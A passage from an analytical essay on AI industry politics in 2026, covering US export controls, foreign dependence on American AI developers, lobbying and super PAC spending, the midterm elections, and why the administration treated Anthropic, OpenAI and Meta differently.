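Nvidia's claims about security deserve the most suspicion because they always favor selling more chips. Huang argues that giving up the Chinese market is a disservice to the United States. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them. It also somewhat weakens the case for controls, since China is building its own industry either way. Chinese developers also get around the controls. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. That supports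 Anthropic's request for tighter rules, but it also means the existing rules haven't protected American developers from competition very well.

### Countries that buy access

A country that relies on a foreign developer also relies on the government that regulates that developer. This danger became obvious in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required licenses before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.

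Competition among American AI developers does little to protect a foreign government from US restrictions. If Anthropic raises its prices or refuses a contract, a European ministry can go to OpenAI or Google. But Washington can restrict all three at once, and the ministry's alternative would then be a Chinese or open-weight model.

The November rule may increase this dependence. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This makes sense for security, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but as a result Malaysia will probably rent more of its computing power from Americans.

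This gives an American developer and its government joint leverage over the countries that buy from them. If the developer asked a foreign government for a looser copyright law or cheaper electricity, that government would know that American officials also had a say in whether its supply continued. But the leverage is joint only when the developer and the American government want the same thing. In June they did not, and Anthropic lost customers because of a decision made in Washington. A foreign government would have lost access even if it had granted Anthropic many favors.

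Countries that buy chips and models can reduce the risk, but every way of doing so has limits. Training their own frontier models is unrealistic for nearly all of them, because the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the best model would cost 8 to 43 times as much to train in three years as it does today. Europe has a €30 billion plan for large AI data centers, but most of the money is missing (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). The centers would presumably also need American-designed chips.

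Running open-weight models domestically is cheaper, but how well they work for cyber defense is less clear. In July, British and American government testers gave the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network to break into. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. Newer open-weight models have come out since, but a country relying on them would probably still be defending itself with weaker models than its attackers might have.

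*Sovereign by necessity?* also recommends negotiated guarantees of access. The US government would have to provide these, because a developer can't promise to keep supplying a customer if its own government forbids it.

A few countries have something to offer in return. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and the Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that the danger of such a bottleneck is losing the input altogether, since even a large price rise would barely change the cost of the finished product. American developers could not quickly replace either country, so both can bargain with Washington over access to models. Britain and most other buyers have much less to withhold.

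## Whether lobbying money explains the results better than indispensability

The US government depends little on cryptocurrency companies, yet they have done well in Washington. Fairshake, the industry's main campaign group, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, according to CNBC. Perhaps AI companies succeed through money, access to officials and shared ideology, as other industries do, and being hard to replace adds little.

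The moratorium on state AI laws, a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, fits this explanation quite well.

### What the lobbying totals count

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A year earlier they had spent $360,000 and $560,000. The totals come from the companies' own disclosures and cover all their federal lobbying, whatever the subject. They rose again in the second quarter, but the older technology companies still spent more:

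| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have included the income that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count some of the money twice.

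Totals for the whole industry are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure can include all the income on a filing that mentions AI, even if most of the work was about taxes. The search terms also included "robotics" and "smart glasses", and the total leaves out what companies reported in their own filings. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that eleven Big Tech companies spent more than $105 million that year on federal lobbying of every kind.

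Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts lobbyists rather than spending, and found that 3,570 of them worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than in 2022. A hospital lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as someone who works only on AI. Some of the lobbyists counted worked against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and its chairman told Bloomberg Government that the White House had moved toward its position.

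The lobbying boom therefore shows that AI has become important to a lot of people, but it is little evidence of who is winning. Registered lobbying is also the smaller part of what companies spend on politics. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent a little over $3.5 million on it in the first half of 2026. The company has given more than ten times as much to a campaign group.

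### Trips, donations and former officials

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, an offshoot of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026, where they spent three days on tours and at dinners and briefings with executives of companies such as Dell, Nvidia and Google. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two Democrats who help run their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides got back, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft to override state laws on AI development, and the trade association praised it.

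The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the bill, because a 269-page bill takes more than four days to write. It would also have required safety audits twice a year, whereas the association and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards, and the next version overrode fewer state laws. The trip is better evidence of access. An aide who has had dinner with a company's lobbyist will probably take the call when the company wants a clause changed, and most consumer groups can't afford to fly a dozen people to Texas.

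Donations to the president's causes may be worth more than access to congressional aides, because the White House has made most of the administration's AI policy. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* makes this point about donations to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and to Trump's White House ballroom.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million of their own money to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) identifies Brockman as its largest single donor. Officials presumably know where he works. No public evidence ties the gift to a particular decision, but a donor who wants general goodwill has no reason to ask for a specific favor, so the linkage test would probably miss this kind of influence.

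Several companies have also hired people who know the Trump administration. Meta brought in Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to help lead its AI strategy. Anthropic initially hired from the Biden administration instead, bringing in Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the export rules that Trump scrapped, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the US AI Safety Institute.

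After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm well connected to Trump's circle. It also brought in Republicans such as Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. A company can want such people for their expertise, but Anthropic's turn to Republicans suggests that it wanted access too.

### The two campaign groups

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million.

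The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has a separate arm for each party, so it can support friendly candidates in both. An affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the industry's political spending.

Public First Action, a nonprofit with several super PACs, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without them. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, before the second gift.

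A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic's first $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy. But the donation may still help the group campaign, because it frees other donors' money for that purpose. The group doesn't disclose those donors, although its head, Brad Carson, says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

The two groups disagree less than their advertising suggests. Carson would accept federal preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, and Leading the Future says it doesn't oppose state laws as such. Still, Public First Action is a problem for the simplest version of the money theory. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that favors AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First Action has raised $80 million, partly from a frontier developer. Leading the Future has raised more.

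### The race against Alex Bores

The groups' largest direct fight was the June primary for a safe Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. That was more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

Estimates of the spending for Bores differ, apparently because they cover different groups. Stan (2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) cites a total of nearly $19 million from three AI-focused committees, while Earle gives $10 million for groups affiliated with Anthropic. By all of these figures, his AI-funded supporters outspent Leading the Future, by about two to one on the higher ones, but Bores finished a close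 second.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's advertising made any difference, it helped one supporter of safety rules get into Congress instead of another. The group didn't publicly celebrate the result, according to a comment in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Such a campaign might still frighten other legislators by showing that writing an AI bill can bring $8 million of attack ads. But the attention also made Bores much better known. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He ran openly against AI money and won his June race for the state Senate.

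### The November elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to Stan. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

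Most of the Republicans backed by either AI camp in the closest races lost too. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The groups' overall win rates look much better than this. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries. But a campaign group can get a high win rate by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this point about Fairshake, which claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

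Many of the wins are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI. The Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate who went on to win the nomination. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An ad like that can make a candidate grateful to its funders without persuading anyone that AI needs less regulation.

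Candidates with crypto or AI backing lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Crypto groups supplied most of the industries' money, so this is only weak evidence about AI groups.

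The election was also a bad test of whether campaign money works. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress with help from voters' anger over data centers. The industries' most expensive efforts in competitive races had backed Republicans, who might have lost by more without the money. Donors also tend to spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing winners with losers can't isolate the effect of the ads.

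The results do show that AI money couldn't overcome a strong year for Democrats or make AI companies popular. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future may have reached a similar conclusion, since it still had just over $20 million when the election ended. It had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

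White thinks the crypto groups' power in Congress depends largely on legislators' fear of them, and that losing weakens it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. Its main goal, a national rule that overrides state laws, became harder to reach after the election.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

If being hard to replace matters most, the most favors would go to the company that the government would struggle most to replace, but if money and loyalty matter most, they would go to the most generous company.

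| Company | How hard it was to replace | What it offered the administration | How the administration treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very hard for classified work in early 2026, and again for Mythos | No donations to Trump, by Amodei's account, and two refused contract terms | Barred it from Pentagon work and put export controls on its best models |
| OpenAI | Easier, since rivals sold similar models | The Brockmans' $25 million and the words "all lawful purposes" | Gave it classified work, but asked it to delay a model |
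| Meta | Easier still, for most government work | Money for the inauguration and the ballroom, and Republican hires | Spared it similar attacks, but didn't drop an antitrust suit |

Indispensability explains the results poorly, because the administration was harshest toward the developer it found hardest to replace. The theory can be right only if dependence made the punishment milder than it would otherwise have been. Dependence might explain why the government relaxed its export controls on Mythos in June after about two weeks. But the government could also have relaxed them because Anthropic had by then sent security researchers to Washington and put executives other than Amodei in charge of the talks, or because more than 100 outside experts had called for an end to the controls.

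Money explains the results better than indispensability does, although not because of lobbying. Anthropic spent more on registered lobbying than OpenAI in both of the first two quarters and got much worse treatment. Anthropic told Congress that its first-quarter lobbying covered supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", so it was spending more because it was in trouble. The comparison therefore doesn't show that lobbying backfired.

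Donations explain the results better than indispensability does, but Meta's case does not fit this explanation well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reason to fear Trump, who had threatened him with life in prison. Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund, put a Trump loyalist on Meta's board and replaced the company's content moderation with a system of user notes. The obvious large favor to seek in return was an end to the federal antitrust suit against Meta, but he failed to get Trump to drop it, according to Kahn. Meta won the case in court in November 2025, but the Federal Trade Commission appealed.

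Kahn thinks that flattery and donations have nevertheless kept most of the technology giants from becoming targets. This suggests a weaker version of the theory, in which money buys protection from an angry president more reliably than it buys new policy. That would explain why Meta avoided the treatment Anthropic received but couldn't get the government to drop its lawsuit against the company, and why AI companies still don't have a preemption law despite having friends in the White House.

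On June 26 OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of a new model, GPT-5.6, because the government had asked it to. Brockman's $25 million didn't prevent the request. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a similar request that month, to withdraw its Fable model voluntarily, and the government then imposed export controls. The clearest difference between the two companies in June was that OpenAI did what officials asked. A company that had given Trump no money might have done equally well by agreeing.

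Amodei wrote in the leaked message, for which he later apologized, that officials disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He also cited its support for regulation, its warnings about jobs and its red lines. Kahn thinks he was probably right. Most of these reasons have nothing to do with money, though, and Amodei was writing to employees he wanted to keep.

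Shared ideology probably accounts for much of the difference. In 2023, David Sacks accused leading AI companies of seeking rules that only they could follow. JD Vance, then a senator, warned in July 2024 that regulation might entrench the incumbents. Both held these views before Leading the Future existed, so its money can't have created them. Donors may have given to politicians who already agreed with them. If so, the administration would have opposed state AI laws even without the donations.

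### Why so few cases can't settle it

Anthropic differed from OpenAI in almost every way that might have affected how the government treated it. It was harder to replace, gave Trump nothing, supported state safety laws, hired Biden's officials and refused the Pentagon. A comparison of two or three companies can't separate the effects of these differences. It would help to have a developer that was equally hard to replace but gave generously to Trump, and one that was easy to replace but just as defiant, but none of these three companies fits either description.

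When Democrats take over Congress in January, Anthropic's politics will be more welcome there, but that change won't make its models harder to replace. If legislators then treat the company better, political sympathy would be a more likely reason than indispensability. This would be weak evidence about the Pentagon, which will still answer to Trump.

Researchers could learn more from hundreds of small decisions than from a few famous disputes. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments on AI policy is a useful model because it links each piece of evidence to the organization that submitted it. The researchers tested whether businesses swamp agencies with information, and they could also see that a small group of organizations made more than half of the commenters' self-citations.

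But Tran and colleagues included only proceedings that led to a published government response. Their data would therefore exclude any case in which an industry persuaded an agency to quietly drop a proposal, which is often the outcome a company wants most.

The study covers only what agencies received, so the next step would be to list what each company asked for and check whether the final rule contained it. Research on other industries is mixed. Some studies that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules, while others, which used computers to analyze very large numbers of comments, found only weak links between requests and results.

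If there were enough AI rules to compare, researchers could test whether agencies grant more requests to the companies they rely on or to those whose leaders donate. They could also follow one company over time to see whether its success rate falls when a good substitute for its model appears. This would require monthly data on how much each agency relied on each model, which agencies seldom publish.
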